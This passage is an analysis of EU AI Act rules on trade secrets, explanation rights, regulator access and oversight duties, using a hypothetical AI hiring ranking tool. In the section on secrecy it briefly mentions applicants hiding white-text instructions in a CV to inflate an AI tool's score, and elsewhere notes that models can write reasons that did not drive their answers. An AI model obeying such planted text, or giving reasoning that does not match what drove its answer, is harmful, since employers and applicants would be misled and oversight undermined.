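The most important court decision on secrecy and explanation concerns a person affected by a score, not an overseer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the Court of Justice calls CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy.

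The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. D&B went to court and argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, D&B in particular claimed secrecy for its calculation logic and exact data sources.

D&B lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain her score. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although she had lost the contract because of the opposite result.

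The City of Vienna then refused to enforce the decision, and CK challenged the refusal in court. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought D&B should disclose at least the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have had to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

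On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show the person which of their data the company used. A company must give this explanation even if its calculations are complicated. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

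The ruling therefore requires more explanation than D&B gave, but disclosing the formula would not count as an explanation. This weakens a common argument for secrecy, since a company can often explain a decision without revealing what it most wants to protect.

D&B also could not decide what was secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret. The court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the authority or a court must weigh each case, and that the person should not be refused all information.

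The Court of Justice does not settle the dispute itself, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), so the case went back to Vienna. More than five years had passed since the 2019 decision in CK's favour, and few rejected job applicants would persist for that long.

The ruling concerns a GDPR right that covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and it does not determine what the small firm must tell a recruiter. Margoni and King argue that its logic extends to the AI Act, so that providers cannot simply certify for themselves what is secret where fundamental rights are at stake. The principle is persuasive, but no court has yet had to apply it to Article 13 of the Act.

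### The rejected applicant's right to an explanation

The AI Act requires deployers to give affected people, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right applies when the deployer used the output of an Annex III system to make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt.

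AlgoSoc, an academic research programme, has published an opinion arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It could still fill an important gap in hiring. If the employer rejects the candidate in 212th place without anyone opening the application, the decision is arguably fully automated and the GDPR applies. But if a recruiter reads the application and rejects the candidate partly because of the score, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 does.

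BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC, the European consumer federation, campaigned for the article. Its demand goes further than the article, which does not specify how much detail an explanation needs. But an applicant told only that "the system assessed your profile" has nothing to challenge.

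Article 86 contains no trade-secret clause, but it allows exceptions under EU law, or under national law that complies with EU law. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a national exception for everything that might reveal a trade secret would probably not comply.

The right also helps the overseer indirectly. The employer has to give the explanation but did not build the tool, so it should check before buying that the small firm can supply the main reasons for a score. Once rejected applicants can get those reasons, the small firm can hardly insist on keeping them from recruiters.

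It is not clear when applicants can start using this right. According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 25. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1, and they apply to hiring tools only from December 2027. An employer that received a request today could argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system.

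### Reasoning text that customers cannot read

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that this helps a model plan, consider alternatives and solve harder problems. For the ranking tool, these steps might include a sentence where the model mistakes a candidate's two years of parental leave for unemployment. Showing the steps to the recruiter would be natural, but the small firm may never receive them.

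Anthropic tells customers that they see a summary of a model's reasoning, "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models leave out even the summary unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models but offers summaries. The cloud company Vercel documents the same summary option for customers who use OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, through its service.

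By contrast, anyone can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on their own computers, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to return their full reasoning text. The small firm could get the text by switching to one of these models, though its rankings might be less accurate.

The companies barely explain the restriction. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* (2025) refers to "preventing misuse" without saying what kind. The obvious commercial worry is that competitors could train models on the text, which would give them worked solutions as well as answers. That would be a strong reason for secrecy, but it is an inference, since Anthropic's page does not mention competitors.

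Anthropic charges customers for the full text of the model's reasoning, even though they can read only a summary. It also returns the reasoning in encrypted form so that customers can send it back in the next exchange. The small firm could therefore store a record of how the model reached every score but be unable to read it.

A summary is a weaker basis for oversight because it may leave out an important detail and because, as Anthropic explains, a different model writes it. A recruiter would therefore be reading one model's account of another's work. Summaries can also be missing. In an OpenAI forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI confirms that two older models sometimes left them out, especially when the model could use tools, and that customers must verify their organisation to receive them. Another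 thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reports empty summaries from three newer models at one setting. A provider that builds its oversight screen around summaries needs to plan for cases where the summary is missing or empty.

For routine work, recruiters would gain less from the full text than this suggests. If the model wrote 1,000 words (an invented figure) about each of 200,000 applications, a recruiter reading 240 words a minute would need almost 14,000 hours to read it all, at a cost of about €444,000. The text may also not show what determined the score, because a model can write down reasons that did not drive its answer.

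The small firm's testers have a better claim to the model's full reasoning. They could search the reasoning from a few thousand test applications for mentions of age, pregnancy or nationality, and warn employers about any they found. The firm could argue under Article 25(4) that it needs this access to comply. The model company could reply that the paragraph refers to the state of the art, and that leading companies provide only summaries. If a regulator accepted that reply, industry practice would determine how much model companies have to share.

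### How far the case for secrecy goes

The simplest argument for secrecy is that firms might decide not to develop methods they would have to publish. A good model or set of scoring instructions takes time and money to develop but may take minutes to copy. Mondaq's commentary notes that some AI inventions cannot be patented, whereas trade-secret protection is immediate and can last indefinitely.

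Security is another reason for secrecy, because knowing exactly how a guardrail works makes it easier to get around. An applicant who knew the ranking tool's exact instructions could write a sentence to match them and hide it in white text in a CV to raise the score.

Applicants could also game the tool without hacking it. If they learn that it rewards a certain phrase, many will use the phrase, and the employer will no longer learn anything from it. This matters most when the tool relies on superficial signs of ability. If it rewards a welding certificate that the job requires, telling applicants so helps both them and the employer.

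Enough explanations can reveal a method even if none of them includes code. If a credit score is a starting value plus a weighted sum of twelve factors, anyone with the exact data and scores of thirteen sufficiently different people can calculate the starting value and all twelve weights. The list of other people's scores that D&B might have had to give CK would have made this much easier. A language model has no such short formula, so this risk is smaller for the ranking tool.

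These are good reasons to keep some things from competitors and the public, but much weaker reasons to keep a system's limits from the people who oversee it. An accuracy figure for Polish applications does not help anyone copy the tool, break into it or cheat it. The provider might lose a sale by disclosing the figure, but that would be because the buyer learned something true about the product.

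Critics argue that companies claim secrecy too readily because it is easy to do so. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, who runs a Maltese law firm, writes that companies can invoke trade secrets with little evidence, and that treating basic functions as proprietary can obstruct the transparency duties in Articles 13 to 15. He proposes requiring companies to show specific harm from disclosure and justify a claim within 30 days. His main concern is regulators' access, but the same test would be useful when a provider refuses to give information to an employer.

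Margoni and King question whether some of the information qualifies as a trade secret. They argue that the legal definition generally fits structured, limited know-how better than huge collections of training data from public sources. A company might still have a valid claim to the way it selected and cleaned the data, but it would have to say exactly what is secret and why that has commercial value, instead of treating everything about the data as secret.

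The critics are right about most of the information recruiters need, and the companies are right about weights, code and the exact wording of instructions. It is harder to say who is right about reasoning text, because the small firm has a good reason to want it in bulk, but a competitor would also need bulk access to train on it.

### Explanations without code

The small firm can explain many scores without examining the model's internals. It can run an application through the tool twice, changing one detail, and compare the results. If removing a career break raises a candidate from 212th to 40th place, the recruiter learns that the break greatly lowered the candidate's ranking, and neither the small firm nor the model company has revealed its method. This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* notes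 that explanation techniques can supply information that Article 13 requires about how to interpret a system's output.

Changing one detail at a time can miss the effect of combinations, such as a career break that counts against women but not men. A language model may also give slightly different scores to the same application, so the firm has to repeat each comparison before it can trust the difference. Testing ten details five times each takes 50 extra runs per application, or ten million for all 200,000. It makes more sense to offer the test on request, when a recruiter doubts a score or an applicant challenges it.

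Such comparisons also show only that a detail mattered. To judge whether it should have, the recruiter still has to know that career breaks don't predict how well someone will do the job.

### Tiered access and confidentiality agreements

Another option is to give different people different amounts of information. Margoni and King describe how Article 53 does this for general-purpose models. Authorities can obtain technical documentation, companies that build on the model receive the information they need to integrate it, and the public gets a summary of the training content. For the ranking tool, recruiters could see the limits, error rates and reasons for a score. One specialist at each employer could also see the scoring criteria and run tests. If a dispute arose, regulators or outside experts could examine the full instructions.

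This can work well if recruiters can question the specialist and get answers in time, but it works badly if a company alone decides who gets access. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic tells customers who need the full reasoning text "in rare cases" to contact its sales team. A large bank may be more likely to get access this way than a firm with ten employees, although both have the same duties under Article 14.

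Confidentiality agreements allow companies to share more than they otherwise would. They also help the provider keep its legal protection, since asking recipients to sign one is a reasonable step to keep information secret. But they are expensive to negotiate one at a time. If fifty employers each used four hours of a lawyer's time at €250 an hour, they would spend €50,000 in total, not counting the small firm's own legal fees.

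Standard terms would cost less. Article 25(4) lets the Commission's AI Office recommend free, voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers. The office does not have to write any, and the provision does not cover contracts between the small firm and its customers. It also lists tools, services, components and processes but not AI models, although an AI model might count as a component.

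A confidentiality agreement that covers too much can make oversight worse. If every employer has to keep the tool's errors confidential, fifty of them may each notice a few strange scores for Polish applicants and none will see the pattern. The small firm would see it only if all of them reported back. A good agreement would protect the scoring instructions and leave employers free to discuss errors with each other. It should also state that employers may report risks to the authorities and explain decisions to applicants. The Act requires both, and a recruiter who has signed a strict agreement may be afraid to do either.

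## Disclosure to authorities and outside assessors, and access to customers' data

A confidentiality agreement can let an employer see more of how the ranking tool works, but the employer still cannot tell whether the small firm has left something out. A regulator can check for omissions. It can also examine secrets that the firm would never show a customer, because the law forbids the regulator to pass them on.

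### What regulators and notified bodies may see

Market surveillance authorities have the widest powers. Söderlund (2025) explains in *High-risk AI transparency?* that they can demand documents and technical data from companies, inspect sites unannounced and enter business premises. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the Act also gives them full access to the required documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. The documentation must cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, so the small firm would probably have to show an authority its scoring instructions.

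Source code is a last resort. An authority has to make a reasoned request, the code must be necessary to assess whether the system complies, and checks based on the documents and data must have proved insufficient. The access rules in the Act as adopted in 2024 were as follows:

| Body | When it looks | What it may see | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Mostly after sale, when it chooses to investigate | Documentation and data sets | Yes, as a last resort |
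| Notified body | Before sale and at later audits, for products that need outside assessment | Largely the same, and it can run its own tests | No, but model parameters as a last resort |
| Authority that protects fundamental rights, such as an ombudsman | When its own task requires it | Documentation, and it can ask for tests | No |

The Commission's original proposal would have let notified bodies see source code too. Söderlund suggests that legislators removed this access because providers doubted that these bodies could keep secrets. If so, the change makes little sense for language models, because a competitor would want their parameters (the weights) far more than the code.

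Providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, so no notified body will examine the ranking tool. Nobody outside the firm has to look at the documentation unless an authority investigates. Söderlund considers this reliance on self-assessment a main weakness of the system, and points out that some Annex III uses may be as risky as medical software, which needs an outside assessment.

An authority that investigates the tool may also need information from the model company, which is not the tool's provider. If the authority cannot get that information itself, Article 75(3) lets it ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain it.

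### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it.

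The strictest confidentiality rule protects the state's secrets and does not extend to private providers. When a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only regulators with the right security clearance may read or copy it.

Article 78 leaves authorities free to exchange information with each other and to issue warnings. An authority could therefore warn employers that the tool underrates Polish applications without revealing the scoring instructions. The article also does not apply where the Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure, for example when someone reveals illegal activity to protect the public interest.

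Margoni and King call this kind of confidentiality "reactive". It limits what an authority may do with information after receiving it, but does not excuse the provider from disclosing what the law requires.

### Qualified transparency and authority-mediated secrecy

The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency" in 2010. Expert bodies would see everything relevant, including trade secrets, but have a legal duty not to reveal them, and the public would get the experts' conclusions. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski made a similar proposal, in which a board of technical experts would see the source code and training data and interview the data scientists who designed the system. Söderlund argues that the AI Act largely puts this idea into practice, because it grants access, imposes secrecy, requires expertise and impartiality, and provides the power to impose penalties.

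Under Margoni and King's "authority-mediated trade secrecy", the authority also decides whether the information should be secret in the first place, and the provider has to prove that it is. The authority records its reasons so that a court can review them, and keeps disclosure as full as possible. Margoni and King developed this approach mainly for the training data summaries that makers of general-purpose models must publish, but it would also suit a dispute about a high-risk system.

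Suppose the small firm claims its error rates by language are a trade secret. Under qualified transparency, the authority would read them and decide whether the tool complies, but employers might never see them. Under Margoni and King's model, the authority could reject the claim and order the firm to give employers the figures.

Vague trade secret claims would probably fail. Margoni and King cite a survey of court decisions in which judges routinely rejected such claims, for example that "all company information" was a trade secret. But courts usually rule on secrecy only after a dispute has begun, and a small customer may not be able to afford one. A quick decision by an authority would help the customer.

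### Leaks, expertise and what employers still don't know

Each additional body that holds a secret can leak it. If 27 national authorities each had a copy of the scoring instructions and a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 24%. The Act reduces this risk by letting authorities examine data remotely instead of taking copies.

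Attackers target organisations that assess AI companies. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but considers both incidents near misses.

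Another risk of Margoni and King's model is that an authority may reject a valid confidentiality claim. A court can overturn the decision, but it can't undo the disclosure once competitors have read the material. The authority should therefore wait until any appeal is decided before it releases something as valuable as the scoring instructions.

Both models also depend on experts whom authorities may struggle to hire. Söderlund notes that over 60% of EU companies report difficulty filling posts that need such expertise, and that underfunding has already weakened enforcement of the GDPR. Even with full access, an authority would learn little if it had no one who could test a language model.

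Even good experts may lack a reliable method. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, so safety standards should not depend on judgements whose basis outsiders cannot see. This concern applies less to counting the ranking tool's errors by language, which is routine, than to judging whether recruiters can oversee the tool effectively, for which there is also no agreed test.

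Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether a regulator was independent. Söderlund repeats Pasquale's example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which investigated whether Google favoured its own services in search results. The commission closed the case despite a recommendation to sue, and published only a short statement. Similar allegations in Europe led to a €2.42 billion fine in 2017. The American decision may have been right, but outsiders had too little information to judge.

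Qualified transparency serves employers least well. A regulator's finding that the tool complies does not help a recruiter decide whether the candidate in 212th place deserves an interview. Margoni and King's model is better here because it can bring information to the people who need it. But it does so only after somebody has challenged the firm's claim, and an employer that doesn't know a figure exists is unlikely to ask for it.

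### METR's review of Anthropic

METR recently reviewed how far AI was speeding up the AI company Anthropic's own research. The review shows that an outside assessor can learn a lot under confidentiality, though little of it may reach the public. It did not test compliance with the AI Act, its subject was unrelated to Article 14, and METR had no legal power to demand anything.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions.

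According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on its estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR also saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

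In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. Anthropic then used its right to redact non-public information, and METR states that this removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

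Readers can still judge METR's analysis of benchmark scores, which found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can also see what kinds of evidence are missing, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, but they cannot check how far that evidence supports the overall conclusion.

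The access revealed information that readers of public documents could not have found. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

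METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill throughout. The company could refuse individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it.

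A committee of the British House of Commons has since asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is persuasive, since Anthropic had already shown the evidence to one outside body. However, a committee of politicians might find it harder to keep secrets. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority investigating a high-risk system could require disclosure rather than request it.

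### What providers need from their customers

Confidential information also has to flow from the employer to the small firm. After selling the tool, the firm sees only what its customers' systems send back. It may not know that a new version has started to misread Polish certificates unless it has logs or somebody complains.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, partly so that providers can monitor them after sale. It lists the minimum contents of logs for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match, but has no such list for a ranking tool. A useful log for a ranking tool would contain the job application, the model version, the score, and whether a recruiter overrode it. Both providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months.

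Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. It says deployers "may" provide this data. Deployers have to inform providers "where relevant", but the Act does not give providers a general right to deployers' logs. Providers must therefore rely on their contracts with deployers to get the data they need.

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a tool that systematically ranked women too low could cause one. The provider must then investigate, which is difficult if every record of what happened belongs to a customer.

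Customers have good reasons to hesitate. Job applications contain names, salaries and sometimes illnesses. A job description can reveal an employer's unannounced plan to open a factory. Other high-risk systems handle even more sensitive material. Logs from a tool that prioritises emergency patients contain medical data, and logs from a tool that helps judges research a case may contain sealed evidence.

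### Data protection limits

The AI Act does not override the GDPR. If the small firm ranks applications for the employer, it is usually a "processor", which may use personal data only on the employer's instructions. Once it uses the same applications to monitor its own product, it probably becomes a "controller" for that purpose and needs its own legal basis.

The firm could argue that Article 72 provides a legal basis, because the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation. This argument should work for override rates or a sample of doubtful cases. It is much less convincing for a copy of every application, because the GDPR also requires companies to collect no more data than they need. Article 72 does not specify which data are necessary.

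Data on health, ethnic origin or union membership have extra protection, although the firm may need them to find out whether the tool discriminates. The AI Act allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. Data on gender don't have this extra protection, so checking for bias against women is legally easier.

Consent from applicants would not solve much, because people who want a job may not feel free to refuse, and those who refuse might differ from those who agree. Medical and legal secrecy can also apply separately from the GDPR. In Germany, for example, a doctor or lawyer who reveals a patient's or client's secret without authority can commit a crime.

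### Contracts under which the provider keeps no data

Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will delete inputs and outputs as soon as they have answered a request, a practice often called "zero data retention". A bank or hospital may refuse to buy without it. It also protects the provider, because attackers cannot steal data that the provider has deleted.

Such a promise does not remove the duties in Articles 12 and 72. A provider has to keep only the logs it controls, so the contract makes the employer responsible for storing them. Storage is cheap, since a year's 200,000 applications would need two gigabytes if each record were ten kilobytes. Securing the records and deleting them on time costs more, but the employer must already do this for the applications.

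The larger problem is investigating complaints and incidents. Suppose an applicant complains in May about a ranking from February. The small firm has kept nothing, and the model company has since replaced the model, so neither can reproduce the score. If the employer saved only the final ranking, nobody can find out what happened. A better contract would require the employer to keep the input, the output and the model version, and to give the firm specific records after a complaint or incident.

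### On-site logs, redaction and aggregate reports

The small firm and its fifty customers could share less than full logs in several ways. The costs below use the earlier wage of €32 an hour and invented working times:

| Arrangement | Cost | What the firm does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Logs stay with the employer, and the firm's staff inspect them there | 15 hours per visit, or €24,000 for all fifty employers, plus travel | Patterns across employers, until it has visited many of them |
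| The employer removes identifying details before sending records | About €1,100 for 1,000 applications at two minutes each, or €213,000 for 200,000 | Whatever the employer removed, including signs of bias |
| The employer sends regular totals | Some programming at the start, then very little | The cause of any single error, and anything that nobody chose to count |

On-site inspection gives the firm the most detail and requires the least copying of data. It suits a serious incident at one employer, but would be a slow way to discover a problem that nobody suspects. Remote access would avoid the travel, but the employer would have to secure another connection to its systems.

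Redaction software can delete names and addresses, but a list of past employers and dates may still identify a person, so someone has to check the result. Removing more details makes the data safer but also makes bias harder to find. For example, any redaction would delete first names, which the researchers at the Danish job portal had used to infer gender. The employer could replace each name with a gender label first, but only if it knows in advance what the firm will want to test.

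Totals across employers can reveal problems that no single employer would notice. Suppose each of the fifty employers has its recruiters check 40 Polish applications, and the recruiters catch half of the errors. If the tool gets 6.5% of these applications wrong, each employer will find 1.3 errors on average, compared with 0.3 if the error rate is 1.5%. Finding one error is weak evidence of the higher rate, because an employer has about a 26% chance of finding at least one even at the lower rate. Across all fifty employers, the expected totals are 65 and 15, so the firm could easily tell the two rates apart. It needs only the number of applications checked and errors found, so employers don't have to share any CVs.

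These totals count only the errors that recruiters notice, so an employer whose recruiters accept every score would report none and appear to have the best results. The firm could correct for this by asking employers to plant a few known errors and report how many their recruiters catch. Totals can also reveal information about individuals when a group is very small, such as a single Estonian applicant in a month. Employers can combine such groups or report them less often, but problems that affect few people then take longer to find.

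For the ranking tool, the best combination would probably be regular totals with on-site inspection of suspicious results. An employer may still be reluctant to collect figures that could later show it had rejected women unfairly. The small firm can make reporting a condition of sale, but will find that hard to enforce against its largest customer.

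## How responsibility is divided between providers and deployers

The small firm has a similar problem with oversight itself. It can tell employers how to oversee the ranking tool, for example by asking that recruiters read the weekly sample of low-ranked applications, but it depends on them to do it.

### A weekly sample, from design to use

Suppose the firm sets the sample at 50 applications a week. At six minutes each, this takes an employer 260 hours a year and costs €8,320 at €32 an hour. The Act assigns the steps to the two companies as follows:

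| Step | Company | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the tool needs the sample and that employers can carry it out | Small firm | Article 14(3)(b) |
| Describe the sample in the instructions for use | Small firm | Article 13(3)(d) |
| Use the tool as the instructions describe | Employer | Article 26(1) |
| Assign competent, trained recruiters with authority and support | Employer | Article 26(2) |
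| Choose who reads the sample, and when | Employer | Article 26(3) |
| Monitor the tool and report problems | Employer | Article 26(5) |

If the sample shows that the tool keeps marking down women with career breaks, the employer may have to report the risk and suspend use. If the employer finds a serious incident, such as a breach of equality law, it must immediately tell the small firm, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the firm, the incident-reporting rules in Article 73, which normally bind providers, apply to the employer instead. Banks that follow the internal governance rules in financial services law count as having met the monitoring duty.

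If an employer never reads the sample, the small firm has probably still met its own duty, provided the measure was suitable for employers to carry out (the draft European standard sets conditions for this). One careless customer would not prove that it was unsuitable. But if the firm knows that 40 of its 50 customers skip the sample, it can hardly keep relying on them to read it. It would then need to build a measure into the tool, such as a lock that withholds the next week's rankings until recruiters have entered their results.

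The Act does not expressly require such a lock. *Human oversight of AI systems*, in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, points out that providers must make oversight possible but need not make a system unusable without it. A lock would also have limited effect, because a recruiter in a hurry could open and close 50 files without reading them.

### Whether deployers must carry out the measures

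It is disputed whether the employer that skips the sample has broken the law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but that deployers do not have to take them. They think the duty to follow the instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as requiring deployers only to observe passively and to suspend use if a risk appears. The remaining duty, in Article 26(2), concerns the people who do the overseeing. They criticise how little is required of deployers, who are closest to what a system does in the real world.

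The wording of Article 26, which Eduverse reproduces, mostly supports the opposite reading. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use a system "in accordance with the instructions for use", and Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to set out the oversight measures. An employer that skips the sample is therefore not using the tool as instructed. Gardhouse and colleagues do not address this link. They cite Article 13(1), which binds providers, rather than Article 26(1) for the duty to follow instructions.

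In Principle also concludes that deployers must carry out the measures, although it calls the lack of an express duty to do so an essential defect of the Act. It reads Article 26(3) as letting deployers choose how to oversee a system but not whether to. The paragraph protects their freedom to organise resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that the measures are mandatory.

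Article 27 supports the same interpretation. It requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Their assessment must describe how they implement the oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". A city council with the ranking tool would have to describe the weekly sample and send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority. These duties would have little point if reading the sample were optional.

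Some arguments still support Gardhouse and colleagues. Article 14(5) expressly requires a human check for remote biometric identification, which could suggest that legislators left other checks to the deployer. The Act never plainly says that deployers must ensure effective human oversight, and In Principle has to draft the missing sentence itself. Article 26(3) also says that the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 are "without prejudice" to the deployer's freedom to organise its resources. An employer could argue that this freedom takes priority over an instruction that dictates how it uses its staff.

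The better reading is that the employer must carry out the measure but may adapt it. Reading about 220 applications on one day a month, instead of 50 a week, would probably be acceptable, but dropping the sample would not. It is less clear whether an employer could read only 25 a week because it is short of staff. No court has decided such a case, since the duties do not apply yet.

Even on this reading, the employer's duty is only as demanding as the provider's instructions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noticed this problem in the Commission's original proposal in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A provider willing to take legal risks could write instructions that require little oversight, and a customer who followed them would not be liable.

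The final Act reduces this problem but does not remove it. Employers may prefer a competitor's similar tool if its instructions require 50 hours of checking a year instead of the small firm's 260. The competitor risks a fine if its oversight measures are too weak for Article 14, but its customers only have to follow the instructions, assign suitable people and monitor the tool.

### How the drafts changed

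An earlier, leaked draft from January 2021 gave providers more control. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, it required providers to specify organisational measures and "users", then the term for deployers, to follow them. One of these measures had to ensure that overseers could decide not to use a system or its output "without any reason to fear negative consequences".

The Commission reversed course in the proposal it published that April. The new text emphasised the user's discretion to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's measures. It mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in a recital, which explains a law but does not impose duties.

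The final Act moved the requirements for overseers' competence, training and authority into Article 26(2), which also requires "necessary support". It changed the deployer's "discretion" to "freedom". Legislators therefore strengthened the rules on who may oversee a system but did not restore the provider's say over how a deployer manages its overseers.

This history does not settle the dispute over Article 26. The Commission considered giving providers control over a customer's organisation and decided against it, which supports a broad view of the deployer's freedom. But both the April proposal and the final Act tie that freedom to implementing the provider's measures.

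The division of work partly reflects the Act's origin in EU product safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that this law makes manufacturers responsible for assessing their products because they know most about the design and production. This reasoning suits a recruitment tool less well than a lift or a toy, because the employer knows far more than the small firm about the recruiters' workload and what happens to a recruiter who disagrees with the ranking.

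The Commission had good reason not to give software suppliers control over how their customers manage staff. It is less clear why it dropped the protection against negative consequences. A recruiter who gets a worse appraisal after every override arguably lacks the authority and support that Article 26(2) requires, but would have to rely on the words "authority" and "support", which are very general.

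### The three companies behind the ranking tool

With the model company included, the work on the ranking tool would probably divide like this:

| Task | Model company | Small firm | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | No direct role | Sets a default and a permitted range | Chooses within the range |
| Recruiters' training | Tells the firm about known weaknesses | Supplies material, and sometimes training | Ensures that recruiters have the training they need |
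| Job descriptions | No direct role | Explains what the tool needs | Ensures that they are relevant |
| New model version | Gives the notice and help it has agreed to | Tests the version and answers for the tool | Monitors the results and reports problems |

The Act does not mention alert thresholds, so the first row is based on more general duties. Under Article 14(3)(a), the small firm builds the alerts and must make them strong enough for the risks. But the employer pays recruiters to read the flagged applications, so it has a reason to want fewer applications flagged.

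In the earlier example, recruiters reviewed the 5% of applications that raised an alert. This review cost €32,000 a year and caught 1,200 errors. Suppose that a stricter threshold flags only 2% of applications, and that these contain 35% of all errors (invented figures). Review would then cost €12,800 a year and catch 700 errors. The employer would save €19,200 a year, but 500 more applicants a year would keep a wrong score.

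The small firm should therefore limit how far its customers can change the threshold. It could let employers flag more applications than the default but not fewer, or allow fewer only for low-volume vacancies where recruiters read every application anyway. If the instructions state the permitted range, an employer that bypasses it is no longer using the tool as instructed.

The small firm that provides the hiring tool and the employer that uses it both have some responsibility for training. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign trained people but does not specify who must train them. Under Article 9, providers' measures to reduce risk include training deployers where appropriate. The firm could sensibly teach what the tool gets wrong and what its scores mean, while the employer teaches its own hiring criteria and when recruiters may override a score. The firm cannot check whether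 new recruiters have attended either course.

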